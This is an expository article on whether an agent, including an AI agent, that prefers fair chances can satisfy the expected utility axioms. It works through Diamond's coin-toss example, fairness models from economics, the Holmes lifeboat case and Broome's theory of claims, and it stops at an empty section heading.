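# Ex ante inequality aversion and expected utility: can a fairness-minded AI agent be coherent?

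## What do inequality aversion, expected utility and coherence mean here?

Ex ante inequality aversion is a preference for spreading people's chances evenly. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, an agent with this preference would rather toss a coin than give the good directly to either of them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, rules out this preference when the options are described in the most direct way. Economists have known of the conflict since 1967, when Peter Diamond used a case of this kind to criticise John Harsanyi's theory of social welfare, which was built on expected utility. The conflict now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some researchers argue that any sufficiently capable AI agent will behave as an expected utility maximiser.

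An "agent" here is anything that ranks options and chooses among them, such as a government planner, a parent, a couple deciding where to live, or a machine. The mathematics is the same for all of them because it concerns only the ranking. The parent example comes from the economist Mark Machina, who imagined a mother with two children and one treat. She prefers tossing a coin to simply picking a child. Schwarz retells the case in the textbook chapter *Risk* and thinks it would be absurd to deny that a rational agent can value fairness in this way.

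### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome, as *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines it, is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. The definition matters because much of the dispute about fairness depends on whether "Ben gets the place" and "Ben gets the place after a fair draw" are one outcome or two.

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome with probability 1. Suppose a training course has one place left and Ana and Ben both want it. A is the outcome in which Ana gets the place, and B is the outcome in which Ben does. Tossing a coin for it is the lottery that gives A and B with probability ½ each.

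Lotteries can also be prizes in other lotteries. For any lotteries X and Z and any probability p, the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that runs X with probability p and Z otherwise. Suppose the organisers cancel the course with probability ½ and toss the coin only if it goes ahead. Then Ana gets the place with probability ¼, Ben gets it with probability ¼, and nobody gets it with probability ½. Expected utility theory treats this two-stage procedure and the one-stage lottery with those three probabilities as the same lottery, so an agent who cares about the number of stages as such violates the theory.

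### The four axioms and the theorem

X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, X ≻ Y means that it ranks X strictly higher, and X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's ranking meets a few conditions, it ranks options by their expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the modern version, which has four conditions.

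| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | The comparisons line up in one order. | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. | If X ≿ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p |
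| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. | If X ≿ Y ≿ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ∼ Y for some p from 0 to 1 |

All four axioms have critics. Some object to completeness because a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Others object to continuity because many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for $10. But the same people would presumably cross a road, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 note.

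Independence matters most for fairness, and the usual argument for it relies on the prizes in a lottery being mutually exclusive. If a coin decides between Z and another prize, whoever receives the other prize does not receive Z, so it is hard to see how Z could affect whether that other prize should be X or Y. Goods that a person holds together, by contrast, can affect each other's value. For example, a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one.

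Von Neumann and Morgenstern came close to this reasoning but never stated the independence axiom. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, a 1995 history by Fishburn and Wakker, traces its first appearance in print to two 1950 papers, by Jacob Marschak and John Nash, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In 1952 the economist Edmond Malinvaud explained that von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it implicitly. They had mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries rather than single lotteries, which makes sense only if independence already holds.

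The best-known case against independence is also from the early 1950s, and it involves only one person. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to consider two choices. In one version, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and go for the $2,500 in the second. Yet within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect which option people prefer. People who switch let the appeal of a prize on one ticket depend on what the other tickets would have paid, and an agent who cares about fair chances does something similar.

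The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern is that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o),

where p(o) and q(o) are the probabilities of o under X and under Y. The number u(o) is the utility of the outcome, and each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. The function is fixed except for its scale and zero point: au + b, with a positive, represents the ranking just as well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both record temperature.

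We can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's must be ¾, and if we use 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's must be 4.

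Because the theorem holds in both directions, an agent that satisfies the axioms counts as an expected utility maximiser even if it never calculates anything. If the agent violates any axiom even once, no function u fits its ranking.

Lotteries have given probabilities, as in roulette. Economists call this "risk" and use "uncertainty" for cases such as horse races, where the probabilities are not given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a theory of choice under uncertainty. The agent ranks acts instead of lotteries, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and Savage derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from that ranking. The sure-thing principle takes the place of independence. It requires that if two acts give the same outcome in some states, the agent's ranking of them does not depend on what that shared outcome is. Suppose two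 bets on a three-horse race both pay $3 if the first horse wins. If the second horse wins, one bet pays $0 and the other $1. If the third wins, the first bet pays $7 and the other $5. An agent who prefers one of these bets must still prefer it if the shared $3 is raised to $4.

Fishburn and Wakker show that, under standard background conditions, the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent when the probabilities are known and the agent evaluates an act only by the lottery it generates. In Savage's wider setting, the principle is weaker. It makes the value of an act a sum of contributions, one from each state, but further conditions are needed to make each contribution the state's probability times the outcome's utility, with the same utility function in every state.

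### Three things called utility

The word "utility" has at least three uses, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion in this field. A person's own utility is a function that represents how that person ranks lotteries. If Ana satisfies the axioms, such a function exists for her by the theorem. The agent's utility is a function over whole outcomes, which include what happens to Ana, Ben and everyone else the agent cares about. "Utility" can also mean wellbeing, which is how well a person's life actually goes.

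Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, doubts that a person's own utility measures their wellbeing, and thinks that treating it as a measure has done real damage. In his example, the goodness of a day is the number of hours one spends thinking about philosophy. If utility measures goodness, then one hour for certain is exactly as good as an even gamble between two hours and none. But someone may reasonably prefer the certain hour and still satisfy every axiom. Their utility then rises more slowly than goodness. If it is the square root of the hours, for instance, the certain hour has utility 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71.

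The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 that the theorem's utility scale has no special ethical significance and is only a convenient way of describing choices. Harsanyi disagreed. Broome attributes the disagreement largely to the ambiguity of the word "utility", but grants that Harsanyi had a better argument available. Mongin and Pivato take a more cautious position in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. They say the axioms neither establish nor rule out that a person's utility measures wellbeing, and that further assumptions might establish it.

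The axioms also give no meaning to the claim that Ana's utility is higher than Ben's, because each person's scale and zero point can be chosen separately. Two travellers could have the same preferences and indifferences among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. An agent that dislikes inequality has to compare people's utilities, so it needs a common scale from some other source. Writers on equality nearly always assume such a scale.

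### Equal prospects, unequal results

A social welfare function ranks the options based on the utilities of everyone concerned. It is usually written W(u₁, …, uₙ), with one entry per person. The simplest such function is the utilitarian one, which adds up the entries. Harsanyi derived a weighted version of it in 1955 from the expected utility axioms and a principle of respecting unanimous preferences.

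A utilitarian ranks distributions by total well-being, however it is divided. Suppose one person is at 10 and another at 2, and a transfer moves them to 7 and 5. The sum is 12 both times, so the utilitarian is indifferent, but an inequality-averse agent prefers the second distribution. This preference follows the Pigou–Dalton condition, under which transferring a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else. One way to satisfy the condition is to add up the square roots of people's well-being, which gives 4.58 before the transfer and 4.88 after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) covers rules of this kind, in which an extra unit counts for less the better off its recipient is.

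When outcomes depend on chance, inequality can be assessed at two points. Ex ante means before the uncertainty is resolved, when people have only prospects, and ex post means afterwards, when they have results. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the difference with an example from Adler and Sanchirico. A fair coin will land heads or tails, and the agent must choose between two policies, here called Steady and Swing.

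| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: Ana | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steady: Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swing: Ana | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Swing: Ben | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Swing gives Ana and Ben equal prospects, since each expects 2, but their results are very unequal, because one gets 4 and the other gets nothing however the coin lands. Steady gives Ana a better prospect than Ben, but the gap between their results is never more than 2.

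The policy the square-root rule favours depends on whether the agent applies it before or after averaging over the coin toss. An ex ante agent applies it to the expected utilities in the last column. Steady scores √3 + √1 ≈ 2.73 and Swing scores √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83, so the agent chooses Swing. An ex post agent applies the rule to heads and to tails separately and then averages. However the coin lands, Steady scores 2.73 and Swing scores √4 + √0 = 2, so the agent chooses Steady. A utilitarian is indifferent because total utility is 4 in every case.

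The two agents agree about how bad inequality is but disagree about whether to look for it in the outcomes or in what each person can expect. The ex post agent scores each outcome and averages those scores over the coin flip, as expected utility theory prescribes. The ex ante agent first averages what each person gets over the coin flip and only then applies its concern for equality, so its score for a lottery is generally not an average of scores for the outcomes.

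### Coherence arguments

The safety of an AI agent depends crucially on its goals and beliefs (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). Researchers use coherence arguments to try to learn about the goals of capable agents before anyone has built them. These arguments hold that an agent whose ranking breaks the axioms will, in some series of choices, follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The usual illustration is a money pump. Gustafsson imagines a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can lead the candidate through all three posts and back to the original offer, $60 poorer. According to the argument, developers work hard to make their systems competent, and competent systems avoid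 such pointless losses, so capable AI agents will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Researchers dispute how much of this argument is right.

The candidate got into trouble by breaking transitivity. An agent that cares about fair chances need not do that, but it may break independence. Once the coin has landed and Ben has lost, his earlier chance of winning belongs to a branch of events that is now closed. An agent that still gives weight to that chance is ranking its present options partly by what might have happened, which independence rules out. If coherence arguments do establish independence for capable agents, they count against machines that care about fair chances as much as against machines that anyone can pump for money.

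## Why does preferring a fair coin flip break the expected utility axioms?

In Diamond's 1967 example, a government has one unit of an indivisible good and two citizens with equal claims to it. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the government as choosing between giving the good to the first citizen and letting a random draw with equal chances decide who gets it. The last place on the training course raises the same problem. Let A = (1, 0) be the outcome where Ana gets the place and B = (0, 1) the outcome where Ben does, with Ana's utility listed first. The coin toss is then F = ½A + ½B.

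An agent who agrees with Diamond is indifferent between A and B, because neither person has the better claim, but strictly prefers F to A. Diamond's reason, which Adler and Sanchirico (2006) quote in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, was that the draw gives the second person "a fair shake". Epstein and Segal mention a defence of indifference between F and A, which is that exactly one person ends up with the good either way, but they expect many people to side with Diamond, as the mother in Machina's example does.

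### The proof from independence

The two judgements contradict the independence axiom in three steps:

1. A ≿ B, because the agent is indifferent between them.
2. By independence, mixing each side evenly with A preserves the ranking, so ½A + ½A ≿ ½B + ½A.
3. The left side is A for certain and the right side is F, so A ≿ F. But the agent strictly prefers F to A.

The proof does not use continuity or transitivity, so an agent cannot avoid its conclusion by giving up either of them. It also uses only one part of the indifference assumption, that A is at least as good as B. Steps 2 and 3 therefore still hold if the agent slightly favours Ana, so that A ≻ B, but prefers the coin toss to both. No expected utility maximiser can strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes, because an average is never larger than the largest number averaged.

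### The same failure, state by state

We can also compare the two policies one state at a time.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give Ana the place | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

State-by-state dominance is the principle that if one option's outcome is at least as good as the other's in every state, then that option is at least as good overall. Giving Ana the place and tossing a coin for it lead to the same outcome if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they lead to A and B respectively, which the agent considers equally good. Dominance therefore implies that giving Ana the place is at least as good as tossing for it, which the agent denies.

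Dominance is harder to give up than independence. People who make the Allais choices violate independence, but they need not violate dominance. Rank-dependent utility theory, for example, was designed to allow such choices by weighting outcomes by their rank within a lottery, and it still implies dominance. An agent who applied that theory to whole outcomes like A and B could not prefer the coin toss either.

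Suppose Ana would get the place if the coin lands tails, and the agent can give it to Ben instead. If Ana also wins on heads, the change moves their chances from (1, 0) to (½, ½), and the agent approves. If Ben wins on heads, the same change moves their chances from (½, ½) to (0, 1), and the agent objects. So whether the agent approves of a transfer on tails depends on what happens on heads. Adler and Sanchirico use this kind of dependence to show that every ex ante rule that dislikes inequality violates the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence.

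Diamond accepted this consequence. He was willing to apply the sure-thing principle to individual choice but not to social choice, because he thought society also has an interest in how a choice is made. An agent that takes this position follows expected utility theory when it evaluates each person's prospects and departs from it only when it combines them. As Adler and Sanchirico point out, general attacks on the sure-thing principle therefore don't support the position. Defending it requires a reason why the principle should bind a person choosing for herself but not someone choosing for several people.

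Harsanyi replied in 1975 that, if anything, we should meet higher standards of rationality when we act for others than in our private affairs. Amartya Sen, who had also criticised the use of independence in social choice, answered in 1976 that he did not believe a higher standard of rationality required the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts this exchange and adds that one of Harsanyi's own axioms makes society judge a lottery that affects only one person exactly as that person would. Society can then never be more cautious on people's behalf than they are themselves, which is odd if acting for others calls for a higher standard.

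### Any strictly concave rule has the problem

The conflict extends well beyond Diamond's example, in which the two outcomes mirror each other. Suppose an agent ranks each lottery X by W(U₁(X), …, Uₙ(X)), where Uᵢ(X) is person i's expected utility and W is a strictly concave function, such as the sum of square roots. Strict concavity means that W is higher at the midpoint between two different lists of utilities than the average of its values at the two lists.

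Take two lotteries, X and Y, that the agent ranks equally but that give people different expected utilities. Call their lists of expected utilities x and y.

1. Expected utilities are averages, so the even mixture ½X + ½Y gives people the expected utilities ½x + ½y.
2. By strict concavity, W(½x + ½y) > ½W(x) + ½W(y).
3. Since W(x) = W(y), the right-hand side equals both of them. The mixture therefore beats X and also beats Y.

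Independence would make the mixture exactly as good as either lottery, so the agent violates it.

Such a pair of lotteries exists if the available lotteries let people's expected utilities vary in two independent directions. We can then trace a closed loop through the possible lists of expected utilities. W changes continuously around the loop and ends where it began, so it must take the same value at two different points. The main exception is a group of people whose interests coincide. If Ana and Ben rank all lotteries alike, their expected utilities rise and fall together. Any W that increases with them then ranks lotteries as Ana and Ben do, so the agent maximises expected utility. Epstein and Segal allow for this in their randomisation preference axiom, which requires the agent to prefer an even mixture of two lotteries that it ranks equally only when at least one person strictly prefers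 the first lottery and another strictly prefers the second.

The argument requires only strict quasi-concavity, which is slightly weaker than strict concavity. Epstein and Segal define it as the condition that the midpoint of any two different but equally ranked lists of utilities ranks above both. For example, squaring the sum of square roots leaves the ranking unchanged, so the new function is still strictly quasi-concave, but it is no longer strictly concave.

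The sum of square roots gives Diamond's preference. A scores √1 + √0 = 1, and so does B. The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of ½, so it scores √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41.

This agent would accept a large risk of wasting the place to get a fair draw. In the procedure described earlier, the organisers cancel the course with probability ½ and otherwise toss the coin. Ana and Ben each have a ¼ chance of the place, so the score is √¼ + √¼ = 1. That equals the score for giving Ana the place for certain, so the agent is indifferent between the two, even though the procedure wastes the place half the time. An agent with a less sharply curved function would accept less risk, but any agent whose function is strictly concave, continuous and treats the two people alike would accept some.

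Some rules that are not strictly concave have the same problem. Adler and Sanchirico discuss rules that weight people by rank, which are closely related to the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. With two people, such a rule might count the better-off person's utility once and the worse-off person's twice. A then scores 1, and the coin toss scores ½ + 2 × ½ = 1.5. The Pigou–Dalton condition is enough to explain this result, because the toss changes people's expected utilities from (1, 0) to (½, ½).

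The two kinds of rule treat lotteries differently when chance cannot change who is ahead. The rank-weighted rule gives 11 to both (9, 1) and (7, 2). An even lottery between them gives Ana an expected utility of 8 and Ben 1.5, which also scores 11, so the agent is indifferent to randomising here. The square-root rule gives 4 to both (9, 1) and (12.25, 0.25) but about 4.05 to a coin toss between them, so its agent prefers the toss, even though Ana does far better than Ben however the coin lands.

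Adler and Sanchirico prove that the only rules that give every lottery the same value ex ante and ex post are weighted sums of utilities, with or without an added constant. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal and the agent is a utilitarian.

### Agents with a stake in the outcome

Diamond's government receives nothing itself, but most economic models of fairness are about people who divide money between themselves and someone else. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* that the conflict arises there too. They write (m, y) for an outcome in which the agent gets m and the other person gets y, and they consider only fair coin flips between two such outcomes.

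Their independence property is correspondingly weak, which makes an impossibility result based on it stronger. If the agent ranks one outcome at least as high as another, it must also rank a fair coin flip between the first outcome and any third outcome at least as high as a flip between the second and the third. The property does not constrain lotteries with other probabilities, so even some theories that depart from expected utility satisfy it. For example, models based on prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities, satisfy it because they leave a probability of ½ undistorted.

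Fudenberg and Levine's definitions of fairness are also easy to satisfy. One of them is ex ante fairness "for you". Suppose the agent likes (8, 5) at least as much as (7, 7), so it will not give up 1 to make the other person 2 better off. It may still prefer a coin flip between (1000, 0) and (7, 7) to a coin flip between (1000, 0) and (8, 5). The other person does very badly if the coin lands on (1000, 0), and the agent makes up for this by being more generous if it lands the other way. An agent is ex ante fair "for you" if it reverses its choice like this in even one case.

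Ex ante fairness "for me" can produce the opposite reversal. An agent that would choose (7, 7) over (8, 5) for certain might choose (8, 5) if the other side of the coin were (0, 1000), because it already risks doing badly. Either reversal violates the independence property, under which the third outcome cannot affect the choice between the other two.

The definitions do not specify which division is fair, and they do not require the agent to treat the two people alike or to be indifferent between any two outcomes. So the result applies even to an agent that favours itself or has an unusual view of who deserves what.

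The more practical part of the paper concerns five widely used models: Fehr and Schmidt (1999), Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), Charness and Rabin (2002), Andreoni and Miller (2002), and Cox and Sadiraj (2004). Each gives a formula for how much an agent likes a division of money that is certain.

| Model | Value of (m, y) | How the other person matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt | m − α·max(y − m, 0) − β·max(m − y, 0) | The agent dislikes being behind and, to a lesser extent, being ahead. |
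| Bolton–Ockenfels | v(m, m/(m + y)) | For a given income, the agent likes an equal share best. |
| Charness–Rabin | (1 − γ)m + γ[δ·min(m, y) + (1 − δ)(m + y)] | The agent cares about the lower income and the total. |
| Cox–Sadiraj | (1 − θ)mʳ + θyʳ | The weight θ can be larger when the agent is ahead. |
| Andreoni–Miller | mʳ + δyʳ (with a minus sign in front if r is negative) | The agent gains when the other person gains. |

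These formulas cover only outcomes that are certain, so anyone applying a model to lotteries has to extend it. The standard way is to treat the formula as a utility function u and take its expected value. A coin flip between (1000, 0) and (7, 7) is then worth ½u(1000, 0) + ½u(7, 7), and the flip with (8, 5) is worth ½u(1000, 0) + ½u(8, 5). The term for (1000, 0) is the same in both, so it cancels when the agent compares them. The same happens with any third outcome and any formula, so none of the five models, extended this way, can represent either kind of ex ante fairness, however much weight it puts on equality. Fudenberg and Levine note that Fehr and Schmidt never explicitly call their formula an expected utility, but that their discussion and analysis imply that it is one.

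The other obvious extension is to put each person's expected income into the formula. We can compare the two methods using the Fehr–Schmidt formula with α = ½ and β = ¼. Suppose the agent is choosing between (16, 8) and (15, 17), either for certain or as the payoff for heads in a coin flip where tails gives (1000, 0).

| | For certain | Coin flip, averaging utilities | Coin flip, using expected incomes |
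|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 8) | 14 | 382 | 382 |
| (15, 17) | 14 | 382 | 382.75 |

When the outcomes are certain, the agent is indifferent. It loses 1 unit of income by moving to (15, 17) and dislikes being 2 behind. In the coin flip, the (1000, 0) outcome puts the agent far ahead on average, so the other person's extra money narrows the expected gap. Only the method that uses expected incomes reflects this, and it makes the agent strictly prefer the flip with (15, 17). But this method cannot account for ex post fairness, which concerns whether the two people's results diverge.

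We cannot tell from an agent's choices between certain outcomes whether it cares about equal chances. An agent that scores every certain division by √m + √y could care about them, or it could be an expected utility maximiser that also wants the other person to do well. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that experimenters should pay more attention to people's preferences over lotteries.

### Separating selfish from social preferences

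In *Social preferences and expected utility*, Ismail and Peeters (2023) extend the analysis from fair coin flips to any probabilities and examine more precisely which assumptions produce the conflict. They compare a game Alice plays with Bob to a situation where she faces the same choices and possible payments, but chance takes Bob's place and nobody else is paid. Her game utility represents her preferences in the game, and her selfish utility represents her preferences when she is alone. Her social utility is game utility minus selfish utility, so it measures the difference Bob's presence makes.

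In one example, Bob chooses between two moves by tossing a fair coin. Alice can go left, go right, or toss her own coin. She is averse to ex ante inequality, so she loses 1 unit of utility whenever her expected payment differs from Bob's.

| Alice's choice | Expected payments (Alice, Bob) | Selfish utility | Social utility | Game utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (5, 10) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | (15, 10) | 15 | −1 | 14 |
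| Toss a coin | (10, 10) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Alice's game utility is consistent with expected utility theory because her utility for the toss, 9, is the average of 4 and 14. But this works only because her selfish utility for the toss is also 9, which is 1 less than the average of 5 and 15. Her dislike of tossing a coin when alone exactly offsets how much she likes its fairness when Bob is involved. If her selfish utility also followed expected utility theory, it would be 10 for the toss. Her game utility would then also be 10, which is 1 more than the average of 4 and 14.

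The theorem generalises this. If Alice's game utility is an expected utility, then her selfish utility is also one if and only if her social utility is bilinear, meaning that it is a probability-weighted average over the possible pairs of moves. This holds because the difference between two such averages is another such average. In the example, both outcomes of the toss have a social utility of −1, so a bilinear social utility would also be −1 for the toss, and Alice could not value the equal prospects.

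In this framework, the conflict therefore depends on assuming that Alice obeys expected utility theory both in the game and when she is alone. In the journal version, which has the same title, Seven and Peeters (2026) call this a "stronger joint requirement". Without it, they say, selfish utility can absorb the part of her preferences that does not fit expected utility theory.

This does not make Diamond's agent consistent with expected utility. Alice's game utility, which represents how she ranks her options when they affect Bob, satisfies independence, so in the game she never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of the options it might select. Her preference for equal prospects appears only when we compare her choices in the game with those she would make alone. The proofs by Diamond and by Fudenberg and Levine apply to the agent's overall ranking, whatever it would choose alone. A planner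 who receives nothing in any outcome presumably has a constant selfish utility, which is trivially an expected utility. If its game utility is also an expected utility, the theorem rules out ex ante inequality aversion for that planner.

### Outcomes that list only who gets what

All of these proofs describe an outcome only by what each person receives. The proof from independence, for instance, uses A both for Ana being handed the place and for Ana winning it in the toss. If the agent counts these as two different outcomes, the toss is not a mixture of A and B, so preferring it need not violate independence. Philosophers dispute whether expected utility theory can legitimately be defended this way.

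The proofs also allow an agent to dislike unequal results, as the ex post agent who chose Steady does. Suppose Ana and Ben could share the place by each attending half the sessions, which would give each of them a utility of ½. That agent values sharing the place at about 1.41 and giving all of it to one person at 1, so it prefers to share. If the place cannot be shared, a coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the place to Ana, so the agent has no reason to prefer the toss.

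## Is a fair chance worth anything in itself?

The conflict with independence matters only if there is a good reason to prefer the coin toss, because an agent can drop a mistaken preference and lose nothing. Defenders of the coin toss usually start from cases where several people have equal claims to something indivisible. The best-known real case is a criminal trial.

### Drawing lots in a lifeboat

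In 1841 the American ship *William Brown* struck an iceberg 250 miles from land. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)* describes what followed. The crew and about half the passengers escaped in two boats, but the larger one leaked and was badly overloaded. About a day later, in heavy rain and rough seas, its crew threw sixteen passengers but no crew members overboard to lighten it. A passing ship rescued everyone else the next morning, and a seaman named Alexander Holmes later stood trial for manslaughter.

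Judge Henry Baldwin told the jury in *United States v. Holmes* that if the crew had seen the danger coming, they should have drawn lots. He called this the "fairest mode" of choosing victims. He said that only this or something like it puts people with equal rights "upon an equal footing" and guards against "partiality and oppression, violence and conflict".

Baldwin wanted lots drawn only among people whose claims were equal, and only if there was time. He exempted the seamen needed to navigate the boat, because without them everyone would die. Any other sailors had to give way to the passengers, because a sailor's job is to face the dangers of the voyage on their behalf.

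Holmes's lawyers replied to the prosecution that casting lots at midnight in a sinking boat was easier to suggest than to do. They also argued that the crew's method was "more humane than lots" because it kept husbands and wives together and spared all the women. Someone who accepts this second argument thinks some of the possible results are better than others, so for that person a random draw risks a worse result. Diamond's example avoids this complication by assuming that the agent is indifferent about who gets the good. The jury convicted Holmes but recommended mercy, and Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine.

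### Reasons that cause no conflict

Baldwin gave two kinds of reason for drawing lots. One is that it puts people on an equal footing, which concerns how they are treated whatever happens afterwards, and the other is that it has good consequences, namely preventing oppression and fighting. Epstein and Segal also separate fairness from the prevention of corruption and prejudice, and they mention another possible reason for a draw, that it lets society avoid "playing God" when deciding who gets an organ or goes to war.

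An expected utility maximiser can act on any reason that concerns consequences. Suppose Ana and Ben would each resent it if the organisers simply gave the last place on the course to the other, but neither would mind losing a coin toss. Suppose also that the agent values either outcome at 1 without resentment and at 0.9 with it. Giving the place directly to either person is then worth 0.9, and the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so the agent prefers the toss. This preference satisfies independence because the toss is a mixture of the two outcomes without resentment, not of the two outcomes with it.

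Drawing lots also removes applicants' incentive to bribe officials who could otherwise choose freely. But if Ana and Ben have exactly equal claims, a biased choice between them still leads to one of two outcomes that the agent ranks equally. Bias therefore gives an expected utility maximiser a reason to draw lots only if it has further effects, such as bribes or the same group losing every time. Anyone who objects to a single biased choice with no further effects is objecting to how the chooser treats people.

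We can therefore test what an agent values by removing the consequences of a fair chance. Suppose an unbiased computer will allocate the place, and nobody will ever learn how the choice was made. If the agent still strictly prefers a random draw to either direct allocation, it values the fair chance in itself, and the proof from independence applies.

### Broome's theory of claims

John Broome's theory of fairness, which he began to develop in the 1980s, gives a reason for preferring the draw even then. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when, if ever, fairness requires random selection, and argued that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets out the theory and defends it against what he considers widespread misreadings.

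In this theory, a claim is a reason to give someone a good, where giving it is also a duty owed to that person. Claims can come from needs, rights, debts of gratitude and other sources, but not every need creates one. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped, but not on most other people.

For Broome, claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement is one of fairness, which he takes to concern how one person is treated compared with others. If people with equal claims all get the same amount, they are treated perfectly fairly, even if they all get nothing.

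| Option | Equal chances? | Equal results? | Does anyone benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the place empty | Yes, none | Yes | No |
| Toss a coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give Ana the place | No | No | Yes |

Leaving the place empty is the fairest option, tossing a coin is second, and giving Ana the place is the least fair. Tossing a coin does as much good as giving Ana the place and is fairer, so it is better overall. Whether it is better than leaving the place empty depends on how much the benefit matters. A doctor who can treat only one of two patients should obviously treat one of them. But Piller imagines children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win a draw. He says Broome's theory implies that they have a point when they complain that the draw would be unfair.

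In 1988, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager defended lotteries in a different way, arguing that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal chances, so that each person gets a fair share. Piller objects that the good is not really divided, because one person still ends up with all of it. The philosophers Peter Stone and Tim Henning deny that a chance of a good can stand in for the good itself. They take this to count against Broome, who had described an equal chance as a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim. Piller replies that Broome's argument requires only that giving people equal chances is one relevant way of treating them equally, not that chances are goods.

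The two defences support different agents. Suppose again that Ana and Ben could share the place by each attending half the sessions. Sharing and tossing a coin both give them expected utilities of (½, ½), so an agent that applies the square-root rule to expected utilities is indifferent between the two options. Its indifference fits the idea that an equal chance is as good as an equal share. On Broome's account, sharing is fairer because it equalises results as well as chances. His theory therefore supports an agent that cares about people's results as well as their chances.

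Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives chances less weight than Broome does. He argues that the fairness of a lottery should never outweigh fairness in the outcome, so it can matter only when outcomes are equally fair. This is still enough to create the conflict, because the outcome is equally fair whether Ana or Ben gets the place. The fairness of the toss then makes it better than either outcome, which independence forbids.

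### When claims or numbers are unequal

If one claim is stronger than the other, Broome's rule of proportion suggests a weighted lottery in which the person with the stronger claim has the better chance. An agent that prefers this lottery to simply satisfying the stronger claim also violates independence, because it ranks the lottery above the better of its two prizes.

The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries highly implausible. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life, another needs it to save a little finger, and the life is a thousand times more important than the finger. Hooker sees no reason to give the second person even a 1 in 1,000 chance, and thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

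Piller thinks the difference in benefits distorts this example, so he replaces it with one where the benefit is the same. Two people finish a job early, and one of them can go home. If one did much more of the work, Piller agrees that it would seem unfair for a weighted draw to send the other home. But if one did only slightly more, he thinks a weighted draw is a good idea. Broome makes the same point about two hungry people. If each should have a 50% chance of the food when they are equally needy, he finds it implausible that one should have no chance after becoming very slightly less needy.

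According to Piller, Broome's theory can accept both judgements because it counts unfair results as well as unfair chances. If one claim is much stronger than the other, the theory recommends satisfying it, because the weaker claimant might win a draw and that result would be very unfair. If the claims are close, a win for the weaker claimant would be only slightly worse, so the theory may recommend a draw.

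Fairness can also be outweighed. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should simply save the five, because the greater good of saving them outweighs the unfairness.

### Harsanyi's objections

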